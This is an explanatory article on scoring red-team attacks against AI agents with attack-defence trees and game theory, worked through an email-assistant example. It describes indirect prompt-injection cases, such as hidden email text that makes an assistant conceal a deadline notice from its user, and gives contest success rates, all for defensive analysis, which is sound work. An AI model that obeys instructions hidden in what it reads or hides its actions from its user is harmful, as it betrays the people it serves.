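# Attack-defence trees and zero-sum games as a way to score red-team attacks on AI systems

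## What red-teaming measures and what a tree of attacks and defences adds

An attack-defence tree is a diagram of a contest over one security goal. Its root is what one side wants, for instance a document from a company's files. The branches split that goal into steps. The other side can attach a countermeasure to any step, and the first side can then try to defeat it. Computer scientists defined these trees formally in 2010 and proved that, when every outcome is a yes or no, they are equivalent to a standard kind of two-player game. Red-teaming is a looser practice in which people or programs attack a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. Developers of AI systems do this often and publish success rates for the attacks. But a defender with a budget needs an estimate of what each possible defence would change and what it would cost. Solving an attack-defence tree as a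 game is one way to look for that estimate.

### Who attacks, and what they record

The attackers are often a company's own staff. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, describe red-teaming more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. For each attack, their team records the system, the actor being imitated (such as a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm), the techniques, the weakness that let the attack through, and the impact. In one example, a scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises email. The assistant follows them because it cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from the material it is reading. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking if the system can act as well as write. The red team looks for such weaknesses, and the product teams develop the fixes.

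*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants controlled one piece of the material an AI agent would read, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. They had to make the agent carry out a given harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant for urgent emails, and the attacker hides text in a marketing email to make the assistant mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most scenarios a second judge graded the agent's final reply for concealment.

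The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automatic, counts as successful. In the contest, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack for 13 of the 37 tasks.

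### Why a success rate does not pick a defence

Suppose a firm runs an email assistant and has money for one improvement. The contest could help it choose a model, and *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends comparing models this way when choosing one. The contest would not help the firm decide whether to buy a mail filter or have staff approve outgoing messages, because it compared models and did not vary the defences around them.

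Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6 measure the effect of a defence. VentureBeat reported from the company's February 2026 system card that an attack on an agent working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore lowered the success rate by 21.5 percentage points at a fixed attempt budget (the number of tries the attacker gets). A buyer would still want to know how much delay the safeguards add, how many legitimate requests they refuse, and how an attacker would respond to them. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards, so adding them would have had no measured benefit there.

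Attackers also change their methods to suit the target. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, tested an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Averages can also mislead. The mean success rate over five malicious tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded far less often than the average and would have done far more harm. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that rates like these depend on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as much as on the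 model.

Counting successful attacks has a different problem. Many of them may be near-copies of one another, so the count is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities a system has. Dziemian and colleagues found that 63 of the winning entries they analysed were near-copies of one template, a text that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, these copies worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger set of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

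Models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a broader test by Gray Swan, the firm that hosted the contest. As models improve, the rest of the system matters more. An attacker who cannot manipulate the assistant may still steal an employee's password, which success rates for prompt injection don't measure.

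### Attack trees, and trees in which attacks answer defences

Security engineers have had attack trees since the 1990s as a way to compare different routes to the same goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as an example. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. Its children are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. The root is an OR node because any one of these is enough. An AND node requires all its children. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

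The analyst then gives each leaf a value, which may be as simple as "possible" or "impossible", and passes the values up the tree. With prices the rules are:

- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its children

A tree is more useful than a list of attacks when the owner is considering a defence. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Better pay for that person might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost $60,000, because the thief could hire thugs to threaten somebody instead. The defence would add $60,000 to the bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the attack. Schneier also used a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, to point out that users argued about the length of the encryption key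 even though an attacker could get the message with much less effort by using a program that records keystrokes.

In the safe example, the defence appears only as a changed price, calculated outside the tree, and the tree does not show what the attacker might do to overcome it. Later proposals did include defences, but mostly as a single layer, as Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) observed in *Attack—Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*. Attackers look for ways past a new defence, and defenders then add another. Attack-defence trees, which the same researchers introduced in 2010, can represent any number of these layers. A countermeasure is a subtree that belongs to the other player and has its own sub-goals, and any node in it can have a countermeasure too. Both players have the same means available, so the root can also be the defender's goal.

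Automated red-teaming tools also use trees, but to search for prompts. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each node is the state of a conversation with the target model and each branch is something the attacking model might write next. The system prunes branches that drift off topic and rewards those that end in a harmful answer. Its tree has no countermeasure nodes and no defender making choices. The search produces a better attacker, whose success rate could at most supply the value of one leaf in an attack-defence tree.

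### Games in tree form

A game in extensive form is a game drawn as a tree of moves. Each branching point belongs to one player, who picks a branch, and each end of the tree carries the payoffs. The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number at each end is enough. Here is one with three moves and made-up numbers, which stand for the thief's gain and the owner's loss:

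```
Thief: stay away ............................  0
Thief: try
   Owner: do nothing ........................ 10
   Owner: block
      Thief: give up ........................  0
      Thief: work round the block ...........  4
```

Both players know the whole tree and see each move as it happens. Solving the game starts with the last decision. A thief who meets the block gets 4 by working round it and 0 otherwise, so the thief works round it. The owner can foresee this and blocks, because blocking loses 4 and doing nothing loses 10. At the start, then, trying is worth 4 to the thief and staying away is worth 0, so the thief tries. This procedure is called backward induction, and its result, 4, is the value of the game. The thief can guarantee at least 4 by trying and then working round any block, and the owner can guarantee losing no more than 4 by blocking.

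Without the thief's last move, a block is final and the value drops to 0. An analyst who stopped after one layer of defences would have reported that the owner was safe. The small worked example in Kordy and colleagues has this shorter structure, but its only outcomes are a win for one side or the other. Their paper proves that any win-or-lose game of this kind can be converted into an attack-defence tree, and any attack-defence tree into such a game, without changing the winner.

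### The email assistant

One example illustrates the method from here on. A company's email assistant can read staff mail and files and send messages. An attacker wants it to send out a confidential document.

```
GOAL (attacker): the assistant sends out the document
|                                   either route is enough
|
+-- ROUTE 1 (attacker): hijack by mail      needs A and B
|   |
|   +-- A  a hostile mail arrives
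|   +-- B  the assistant obeys it
|   |
|   x== COUNTERMEASURE (defender)           F or H is enough
|       |
|       +-- F  a filter screens incoming mail
|       |   x== X  (attacker) rewords the mail
|       |
|       +-- H  a person approves each message before sending
|
+-- ROUTE 2 (attacker): C  a stolen login
    x== M  (defender) a second login factor

x== marks a countermeasure against the node it hangs from
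```

Attackers have already tried the mail route. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. On the login route, the attacker signs in as an employee and asks for the document. Approval before sending (H) doesn't stop this attack, because the intruder is the person who approves.

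Even without numbers, the tree shows that some defences are not enough on their own. If a company buys only the filter, the attacker can still get through by rewording the mail. Approval blocks the mail route as drawn, but the attacker can still use a stolen login. If every step either works or fails for certain, the company needs both H and M to keep the document from getting out. That assumption is too crude for a real decision, because a filter that stops most reworded mails is surely worth something, and approving every message may take more staff time than the document is worth. The tree may also be incomplete. It shows no way to defeat H, but many attacks in the contest hid their traces from the user, and a hurried employee might well approve a message that looks routine. Schneier advised passing the tree to someone else to add whatever the first analyst had missed, over several months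 if necessary.

To go further, an analyst has to assign a probability or cost to each attacker's step and a cost to each defence, then solve the tree as a game. Red-team tests could supply some of these numbers, especially for B and X. But the contest's participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing a company usually has neither advantage. The game also may not be zero-sum, because the hours staff spend approving messages are a loss to the company but no gain to the attacker. Can solving the tree still give defensible figures for attack success and defence cost, and under which assumptions?

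## How an attack-defence tree is written and what it means

An analyst needs an exact notation and semantics before solving an attack-defence tree. The notation defines which trees the analyst may draw, and the semantics defines when two trees describe the same situation. Analysts can choose from several semantics, so the same tree can lead to different answers.

### Trees as terms

In their 2010 paper, Kordy and colleagues write each tree as a line of text called an attack-defence term. The player whose goal is at the root is the proponent, and the other player is the opponent. In the email example, the proponent is the attacker. If the root were "the document stays inside the company", the proponent would be the company. Every basic action belongs to one player. OR and AND combine actions into larger terms, and the counter operator c(t1, t2) attaches the countermeasure t2 to t1.

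All the parts of an OR or an AND must belong to the same player. In c(t1, t2), the two parts belong to different players, and the whole term belongs to the owner of t1. For example, c(filter, reword) represents a mail filter that an attacker can evade by rewording the message. The whole term is a defence because the filter is a defence, so the analyst can attach it to an attack.

*Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that protects a building with a guard. A burglar can bribe the guard, overpower the guard with greater numbers and weapons, or steal the keys. Cameras protect against all three.

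```
c( Guard,
   c( OR( Bribe, AND(Outnumber, Weapons), StealKeys ),
      Cameras ) )
```

The company is the proponent here. Sub-goals have names in the drawing, such as "Overpower", but the term omits these names because AND and OR already show how each sub-goal breaks down.

### Working out who succeeds

The analyst marks each basic action as true if its owner takes it and false otherwise. Four rules then give the value of every larger term:

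```
sat(b)                = the value assigned to the basic action b
sat(OR(t1, ..., tk))  = true if at least one part is true
sat(AND(t1, ..., tk)) = true if every part is true
sat(c(t1, t2))        = true if t1 is true and t2 is false
```

The example in the 2010 paper is c(AND(E, F), OR(G)), where E and F are steps of an attack and G is a defence. Suppose the attacker takes both steps and the defender does nothing, so E and F are true and G is false. Then AND(E, F) is true and OR(G) is false, which makes the whole term true, and the attack succeeds. If the defender sets G to true, OR(G) becomes true and the whole term becomes false. The paper calls a term satisfiable for a player if that player has an assignment that succeeds whatever the other player does. This term is satisfiable for the defender, who only has to set G to true.

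The email assistant's tree becomes:

```
OR( c( AND(A, B), OR( c(F, X), H ) ),
    c( C, M ) )
```

As before, A is the hostile mail, B the assistant's obedience, F the filter, X the rewording, H human approval, C the stolen login and M the second login factor. Suppose a company runs only the filter, and an attacker uses A, B and X. X defeats F, so c(F, X) is false. H is also false, so the mail route has no working countermeasure. AND(A, B) is true, so the root is true and the document gets out.

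Under these rules, an extra action never hurts the player who takes it, so evaluating the tree once with every action set to true shows who can win. Here the company wins because H and M are both in place. This shortcut works only when actions are free, so it no longer applies once H and M have prices.

The term also lists B among the attacker's actions, although the attacker does not decide whether the assistant obeys. Marking B true means that the attempt works.

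### One drawing, several meanings

Schweitzer (2013), in *Attack–Defense Trees*, shows two drawings that different analysts might make of the same plan to subdue a guard. One has "outnumber guard" on the left and "use weapon" on the right, and the other reverses them. The drawings are equivalent if order is irrelevant, but they describe different attacks if left to right means earlier to later. The analyst has to decide which reading applies, and a semantics formalises that decision by grouping terms that count as the same scenario. Kordy and colleagues (2014) set out four semantics.

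The propositional semantics turns a term into a logical formula, with c(t1, t2) read as "t1 and not t2". Two trees mean the same if their formulas are true in the same cases. This suits questions about whether an attack is possible. If an attacker must open three doors with one key, AND(OpenDoor, OpenDoor, OpenDoor) means the same as OpenDoor, but working out how long the attack takes requires counting all three.

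The multiset semantics does keep them apart. (A multiset is a set in which an item can occur more than once.) A tree stands for a list of bundles, each consisting of the actions the proponent must take and the opponent's actions that must be absent. The email tree has three:

| The attacker takes | The company does not have |
|---|---|
| A, B | F, H |
| A, B, X | H |
| C | M |

Each row is an exploit path together with the defences that would stop it. This list is a natural starting point for calculating costs, but counting repeats is right only when the action has to be repeated. A defender who fits locks to two doors needs two locks, but an attacker who needs the same stolen login at two points steals it only once, even though the bundle would contain two thefts. Graphs with shared nodes could show that both points rely on the same theft, but Kordy and colleagues left them for later work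 to keep the notation simple.

In both of these semantics, an action either happens or doesn't, and the propositional rules don't distinguish between attempting an action and succeeding at it. Semantics based on De Morgan lattices allow degrees of success. Such a lattice is a set of levels with rules for combining and reversing them. With three levels (ineffective, partly effective and fully effective), OR takes the highest level among its parts and AND takes the lowest. A countered attack gets the lower of its own level and the reversed level of the countermeasure. Reversing swaps ineffective and fully effective, and leaves partly effective unchanged. For example, d in c(b, AND(d, e)) might be only partly effective even when the defender carries it out. If the players take all three actions, the attack fails under the propositional rules. With three levels, the countermeasure is partly effective,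 and so is the attack.

That is closer to how a mail filter behaves, but it is still crude. Two partly effective filters are rated partial, the same as one, so a company can't use the calculation to decide whether to buy a second.

In the equational semantics, the analyst lists the rewritings that leave a tree's meaning unchanged, and two trees are equivalent if those rewritings turn one into the other. For example, the analyst might allow only reordering the branches under the proponent's OR. The table compares this very strict choice with the other three semantics. In it, action d belongs to the opponent and all other actions belong to the proponent.

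| Pair of trees | Propositional | Multiset | De Morgan, three levels | Equational, OR order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR(a, b) and OR(b, a) | same | same | same | same |
| AND(a, b) and AND(b, a) | same | same | same | different |
| AND(b, b) and b | same | different | same | different |
| c(b, d) and b, where d is ineffective even when taken | different | different | same | different |

Schweitzer proved that trees with the same multiset meaning have the same propositional meaning, and that trees with the same propositional meaning have the same meaning under every De Morgan semantics. The proof lists 22 kinds of rewriting that preserve propositional meaning. Of these, 16 also preserve multiset meaning, some of them for one player only. Simplifying a tree before assigning numbers to it can therefore change the result. For example, replacing AND(b, b) with b doesn't change whether the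 attack can work, but it could halve the attack's estimated cost.

### Why defences do not make the calculation harder

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer proved in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that, under the propositional semantics, a tree with several layers of countermeasures is computationally no harder than a plain attack tree.

Their argument starts from the fact that extra actions never hurt the player who takes them. Switching one of the proponent's actions from false to true can change the result from failure to success but never the reverse, and for the opponent's actions it is the other way round. So for each defence, replace the variable "present" with a variable "absent". Now every variable pushes the result in the same direction, and the formula needs only AND and OR. In the email tree:

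```
OR( AND( A, B, OR(F absent, X), H absent ),
    AND( C, M absent ) )
```

This is an ordinary attack tree, so any algorithm for attack trees will run on it. The amount of relabelling grows only linearly with the number of variables. The proof also covers the De Morgan semantics, but the paper leaves the multiset case open.

The argument holds only if the two players share no basic actions. If X and Y could each be both an attack and a defence, an analyst could write OR(c(X, Y), c(Y, X)), which is true when exactly one of them happens. Taking X would then help the proponent if Y did not happen and hurt the proponent if Y did, and no relabelling would make the effect of X consistent.

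"No harder" means no harder than for attack trees, so questions that are slow to answer for those remain slow. Kordy and colleagues point out that a program can check in constant time whether some combination of both players' actions makes a tree true, because the answer is always yes. The tree is true when the proponent takes every action and the opponent takes none. That answer doesn't show whether the attacker can win against a company that defends itself.

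The propositional semantics also allows a tree with any number of layers of attack and defence to be reduced to a list of attacks with a single layer of defences. This is done by repeating steps such as one of Schweitzer's rewritings, which turns c(X, c(Y, Z)), an attack X with a defence Y that Z defeats, into OR(c(X, Y), AND(X, Z)). The attacker succeeds by doing X when Y is missing, or by doing both X and Z.

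### When the order of steps matters

AND does not record which step comes first. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds an operator, SAND (sequential AND), which succeeds only if its parts succeed in the stated order. In its example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. The attacker can use a flaw in the server's file-transfer service (ftp) to upload a list of trusted machines, then use that trust to run commands remotely (rsh), and finally overflow a memory buffer on the server (lobf). Alternatively, the attacker can overflow buffers in both the remote-login program (ssh) and a library it uses for authentication (rsa), in either order.

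```
OR( SAND( SAND(ftp, rsh), lobf ),
    AND( ssh, rsa ) )
```

Neither the propositional nor the multiset semantics can express this difference. Jhawar and colleagues therefore interpret the tree as a set of graphs, one for each possible attack. The attack through ftp is a chain of three arrows, and the attack through ssh has two arrows side by side. For trees without SAND, this interpretation agrees with the multiset semantics.

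Order affects time estimates. If each step takes an hour, the chain takes three hours, but an analyst who wrote it with AND might assume that the attacker can do the steps simultaneously and estimate one hour. Order also affects probabilities, because the chance that a later step succeeds is often conditional on the earlier one having worked. In the email tree, A and B should be SAND(A, B), since the assistant can't obey a mail that hasn't arrived. The success rates from the red-teaming contest are conditional in this way because participants wrote text that the agent was going to read, so they don't measure how often hostile mail reaches an inbox.

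The SAND trees of 2015 contain no defences, but the timing of the attacker's and defender's actions relative to each other also matters. For example, a filter does not stop the attack if the company installs it after the assistant has read the mail. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022) described attack-defence trees as well understood in a static setting but reported no known formal semantics for a dynamic one, in which actions change the state of a system step by step. In *Semantics of Attack-Defense Trees for Dynamic Countermeasures*, Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko (2023) then gave a dynamic semantics in which a tree stands for a set of traces, or sequences of events. The sets that trees can describe are the star-free languages, which can be built from single events by joining sequences and taking unions and complements, without an operation for unlimited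 repetition.

Brihaye and colleagues found that, under an appropriate measure of how deeply countermeasures nest, deeper trees can describe sets of traces that no shallower tree can. Trees therefore can't generally be flattened when timing matters, as they can for yes-or-no questions, and an analyst who stops after one layer of countermeasures may be unable to describe the scenario.

### Choices the attacker does not make

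Horne, Mauw and Tiu point out in *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative* that in most semantics for attack trees, the attacker chooses at every OR node and knows enough to choose well. They consider this realistic when the defences stay fixed, but less so when a company keeps changing its configuration or the attacker cannot tell one target from another.

They propose marking some OR nodes with a box, which means that the environment or an active defender chooses. In their example, an attacker wants to put a database out of action for as long as possible. Disrupting the network causes 20 seconds of downtime. Killing the master node causes 100 seconds, and killing a data node causes 2. If the attacker chooses freely, the worst case is 100 seconds. Now suppose the company has arranged its network so that the attacker cannot pick which kind of node to hit. The choice between nodes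 gets a box, and the calculation takes the minimum there instead of the maximum:

```
attacker chooses everything:   max(20, 100, 2)      = 100
node type outside its control: max(20, min(100, 2)) =  20
```

The attacker does best to disrupt the network, and the policy appears to cut the damage by 80%.

This figure is the same whoever moves first. If the defender commits to exposing one kind of node and the attacker sees which, the result is min(max(20, 100), max(20, 2)), which is again 20. The order matters when the defender makes a mistake, such as exposing the master node. An attacker who sees this will kill the master node and cause 100 seconds of downtime, while one who had to choose beforehand will already have chosen to attack the network. Horne and colleagues therefore also give a stricter way of comparing trees, which accounts for what can happen after a bad move as well as under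 best play.

The 80% reduction relies on the strong assumption that the attacker always gets the least favourable outcome. An attacker who can't tell the nodes apart may still hit the master node by luck. With even odds, attacking a node would cause 51 seconds of downtime on average, more than twice as much as disrupting the network. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities could give more precise results, but defend the box as a simpler method that needs no probability data. Their paper also covers only OR nodes, so the method cannot yet handle a tree like the email assistant's, which needs AND.

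The same difficulty arises with B, the step in which the assistant obeys a hostile mail. If the attacker controls B, as in the standard tree, every hostile mail works unless a defence stops it. If the environment controls B and always chooses against the attacker, the assistant ignores every hostile mail and the company needs no defence on that route. About 3% of attempts in the contest succeeded, which fits neither case.

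## Turning a tree into a game and back

The 2010 equivalence theorem concerns which player can succeed in a tree under the propositional semantics, whatever the other does. To prove it, Kordy and colleagues give one set of rules for turning a game into an attack-defence term and another for the reverse.

The games are win-or-lose, and the players take turns and see each other's moves. In the examples here the attacker is the proponent.

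### From a game to a tree

A player's choice becomes an OR, because one good option is enough. Each option becomes a new basic action, "choose this", and the game that follows becomes a countermeasure to it. The types fit because the players always alternate turns. If the other player can win that game, the countermeasure succeeds and the option fails.

Write T(g) for the translation of a game g. The rules for the attacker are:

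```
attacker chooses among g1, ..., gn
      ->  OR( c(u1, T(g1)), ..., c(un, T(gn)) )

attacker has won, next turn would be the attacker's   ->  a
attacker has won, next turn would be the defender's   ->  c(d, a)
```

The rules for the defender mirror these. The last rule takes its form because a term has to belong to whoever would move next. If the defender would move next but the attacker has already won, the translation must produce a defender's term that always fails, so it pairs a defender's action d with an attacker's action a that defeats it.

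The game between the thief and the owner can serve as an example once every end at which the thief gains something counts as a win for the thief:

```
Thief: stay away .......................... owner wins
Thief: try
   Owner: do nothing ...................... thief wins
   Owner: block
      Thief: give up ...................... owner wins
      Thief: work round the block ......... thief wins
```

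The rules turn it into this term, where t1 and t2 belong to the thief and o1, o2 and o3 to the owner:

```
OR( c( stay, o1 ),
    c( try, OR( c( nothing, t1 ),
                c( block, OR( c( give_up, o2 ),
                              c( work_round, c( o3, t2 ) ) ) ) ) ) )
```

These five lettered actions only mark the ends of the game, and the player who holds one always takes it. Evaluation of the term starts at its innermost part. Action t2 defeats o3, so nothing counters "work round", and "work round" defeats "block". Action t1 defeats "do nothing". The owner therefore has no working answer to "try", so the thief wins, which is the same result that backward induction gives.

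The win-or-lose version drops the amounts, though. Blocking reduced the owner's loss from 10 to 4, which was a good reason to block. Now the thief wins whether or not the owner blocks, so the owner gains nothing by blocking.

### From a tree to a game

This direction is harder, because games have no counterpart to AND. They also have no counterpart to a goal with sub-goals of the same player, since the players must alternate. Write G(t) for the translation of a term t, A(...) for a turn of the attacker and D(...) for a turn of the defender. For terms that belong to the attacker, the rules are:

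```
basic action b   ->  D( A( attacker loses, attacker wins ) )
OR(t1, t2)       ->  D( A( G(t1), G(t2) ) )
AND(t1, t2)      ->  D( A( G(t1) ), A( G(t2) ) )
c(t1, t2)        ->  D( A( G(t1) ), G(t2) )
```

At a basic action, the attacker wins by taking it and loses by skipping it. At an OR node, the attacker picks one of its parts and play continues there.

An AND becomes a choice for the defender, because the attacker can complete every step exactly when the defender cannot pick one that the attacker will fail. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had used this idea for logic decades earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that he treated a sentence as a game between someone who wants it to be true and an adversary. The adversary picks a part at every "and", the first player picks at every "or", and "not" swaps their roles. The rule for countermeasures follows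 the same pattern, since c(t1, t2) means "t1 and not t2". The defender chooses whether to use the countermeasure. If so, the defender must succeed in t2; otherwise, the attacker must succeed in t1.

A turn with only one entry is a dummy move, which decides nothing but keeps the turns alternating. Many turns are dummies, including eight of the 13 in the complete game that Schweitzer draws for the small term c(AND(E, F), OR(G)).

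For the email assistant, the game is readable if one leaves out the dummy moves and assumes that players take their own basic actions when they reach them:

```
Attacker: mail route
   Company: do not counter it
      Company: demand step A .............. A: attacker wins
      Company: demand step B .............. B: attacker wins
   Company: counter it
      Company: rely on the filter
         Attacker: do not counter it ...... F: company wins
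         Attacker: counter it ............. X: attacker wins
      Company: rely on approval ........... H: company wins
Attacker: login route
   Company: do not counter it ............. C: attacker wins
   Company: counter it .................... M: company wins
```

Each play ends at one basic action, and the owner of that action wins. Backward induction starts with the filter, which the attacker beats with X, a reworded mail. The company therefore chooses approval, H, and wins on the mail route. It also wins on the login route, with the second login factor, M, so the attacker has no winning first move.

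A complete attack corresponds to the attacker's whole strategy in this game, not to a single play. To hijack the assistant, the attacker needs both A (the mail arrives) and B (the assistant obeys), but each play passes through only one of them, so the strategy must have an answer ready for either demand. If an analyst only assigned a price to each end point of the game, the attacker would pay for A or B, but never both.

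### What the translations preserve

According to the theorem, a player can force a win in a game g exactly when the term T(g) is satisfiable for that player, and a term t is satisfiable for a player exactly when that player can force a win in G(t). This also holds for branches. If a player wins the game for one branch of a tree, that branch is satisfiable for the same player, so an analyst can trace a result in the game back to the place in the tree that produced it.

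Kordy and colleagues prove the second half by induction. They check basic actions first, then show that a term has the property if its parts do. For example, suppose the attacker owns c(t1, t2) and has chosen a set of actions that makes it true whatever the defender does. Then t1 is always true and t2 is always false, so the attacker succeeds in both parts. By the induction hypothesis, the attacker has a winning strategy in the games for both parts, and so wins whichever one the defender picks. If the attacker's actions can fail, some reply by the defender makes t1 false or t2 true. By the induction hypothesis, the attacker's strategy does not guarantee a win in the game for that part, so the defender picks it.

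The printed proof has a small gap in the OR case. Suppose OR(t1, t2) is true whatever the defender does. In principle, only t1 could be true against some defences and only t2 against others, but in the game the attacker must pick one of them before seeing what the defender does next. The proof relies on picking a true part without ruling this out. The gap is easy to close because extra actions never hurt the player who takes them. If the defender takes every available action, at least one part, say t1, is still true. It is then also true against any smaller set of defences, so the attacker can safely pick it.

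A strategy selects one option at each turn, but a set of actions in the term can include both "stay away" and "try", or neither, so some sets match no strategy. Kordy and colleagues call this a surprising complication in the first half of the theorem. They need a separate proof that the opponent can never use one of these extra sets to beat a plan that wins the game.

The two translations are not inverses. A game made from an attacker's term always opens with a turn of the defender, and the term made from that game belongs to the defender. A round trip therefore cannot return the original term. Even a single basic action of the attacker comes back as a defender's term with six basic actions:

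```
b   ->   OR( c( d1, OR( c( a1, d2 ), c( a2, c( d3, a3 ) ) ) ) )
```

The attacker still wins, because the defender's term is false when all six actions are present. But d1 and a2 exist only because of the translation, so nobody could give them a meaningful cost. Costs and probabilities therefore have to go on the original tree.

The round trip also removes every AND, because the rules for turning games into terms produce only ORs and countermeasures. Kordy and colleagues conclude that, for satisfiability, trees without AND are as expressive as trees with it. For example, c(a, c(d, b)) has the same winner as AND(a, b) if d is a defence that is always available, since the attacker needs a, and b to defeat d. The two trees still differ in meaning, because the formula for the first is true with a alone when the defender leaves out d.

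### Solving the game with one evaluation

One can find out who wins without building the game. Kordy and colleagues proved in their work on computational complexity that extra actions never hurt the player who takes them. Taking all of one's own actions is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does.

Let f(x, y) be the value of the root when the attacker takes the actions x and the company takes the actions y, and let "all" mean every available action. Then:

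```
if f(all, all) is true,   f(all, y) is true for every y:    attacker wins
if f(all, all) is false,  f(x, all) is false for every x:   company wins
```

In the first case, the company has already done all it can, and doing less won't help it. The same argument applies to the attacker in the second case. One of the two cases must hold, so exactly one player can force a win. This agrees with a result Ernst Zermelo knew in 1913, that one player has a winning strategy in any finite win-or-lose game where both players see every move.

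In the email tree, the attacker has four actions and the company has three. Each can be taken or not, which makes 128 combinations. One evaluation of the tree replaces checking every combination. The table shows this evaluation for a company that has the filter and the second login factor, first with human approval and then without it.

| Part of the tree | With H | Without H |
|---|---|---|
| c(F, X), the filter against reworded mail | false | false |
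| OR(c(F, X), H), the company's answer to the mail route | true | false |
| AND(A, B), the hijack | true | true |
| Mail route | false | true |
| c(C, M), the login route | false | false |
| Root | false | true |
| Winner | company | attacker |

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) defines the winner of a scenario by this kind of evaluation. In its example, an attacker can reach a server as an insider with a colleague's credentials, as an outsider, or by stealing the machine. A firewall stops the outsider, but with every action present the root is still true, so the attacker wins. The winner under this definition is also the player who wins the game, by the theorem and the dominance argument.

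Taking every action is a way to find the winner, but it would make a poor plan. Without H, for example, the attacker on the email assistant has no use for a stolen login. To get a plan under the 2010 paper's rules, the player evaluates the parts of each of their own ORs, then chooses the first part in which they succeed. Here this leads to the mail route, with A, B and X.

This argument fails when actions have prices or their number is limited, because an attacker who can try only one route has to choose which one.

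### What a winner does not tell a buyer

Suppose the company has only the filter and is considering H and M. The game gives these results:

| Approval (H) | Second login factor (M) | Open routes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | mail, login | attacker |
| yes | no | login | attacker |
| no | yes | mail | attacker |
| yes | yes | none | company |

If the company can afford only one of the two, the game gives it no basis for choosing, because the attacker still wins whichever route is closed and the game assigns no value to closing just one. The game also doesn't rank the two routes when both are open. The filter makes no difference in any row, because the attacker can always reword the mail.

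The result also doesn't depend on how often an attack works. In the public red-teaming contest, attempts to hijack Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.5, but an analyst who marks B as possible for both models gets the same winner for both. Marking B as impossible for Opus 4.5 would be worse, because participants found working attacks on it.

The solution establishes who can force a win with the moves in the tree, but a missing move can overturn it. Suppose a red team finds that hurried employees approve messages that look routine, and the analyst adds this as an attacker's action R against approval. The company's answer to the mail route becomes OR(c(F, X), c(H, R)). Both parts are false, so the attacker wins despite H and M. Adding attacks can change the winner only from the company to the attacker. Only a new defence or the discovery that some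 step doesn't work can reverse an attacker's win. A company that relies on winning the game therefore has more reason to worry about an incomplete list of attacks than one that already knows it is losing.

The yes-or-no answer is still useful as a first filter. Before calculating what an attack would cost, Kordy and colleagues prune the tree by deleting every branch in which the attacker cannot succeed. In the server example, this removes the outsider's attack because the firewall blocks it. With H and M in place, pruning the email tree for the attacker deletes all of it, leaving no successful attack whose cost could be calculated. That is a strong conclusion, and it depends on the analyst's assumption that these two defences never fail.

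### Extensions that the 2010 paper left open

Kordy and colleagues described satisfiability as a first step and named several extensions. One was to allow games that aren't zero-sum. Both players could then profit, for example if the attacker buys the goal from the defender, or both could lose, if a failed attack still damages the defender. Another was to let outcomes be amounts, such as the cost or gain of a player's actions. They also wanted to find counterparts in trees to games with incomplete information, where players don't know all the facts of the game, such as what the other side wants, and games with imperfect information, where players don't see all the earlier moves.

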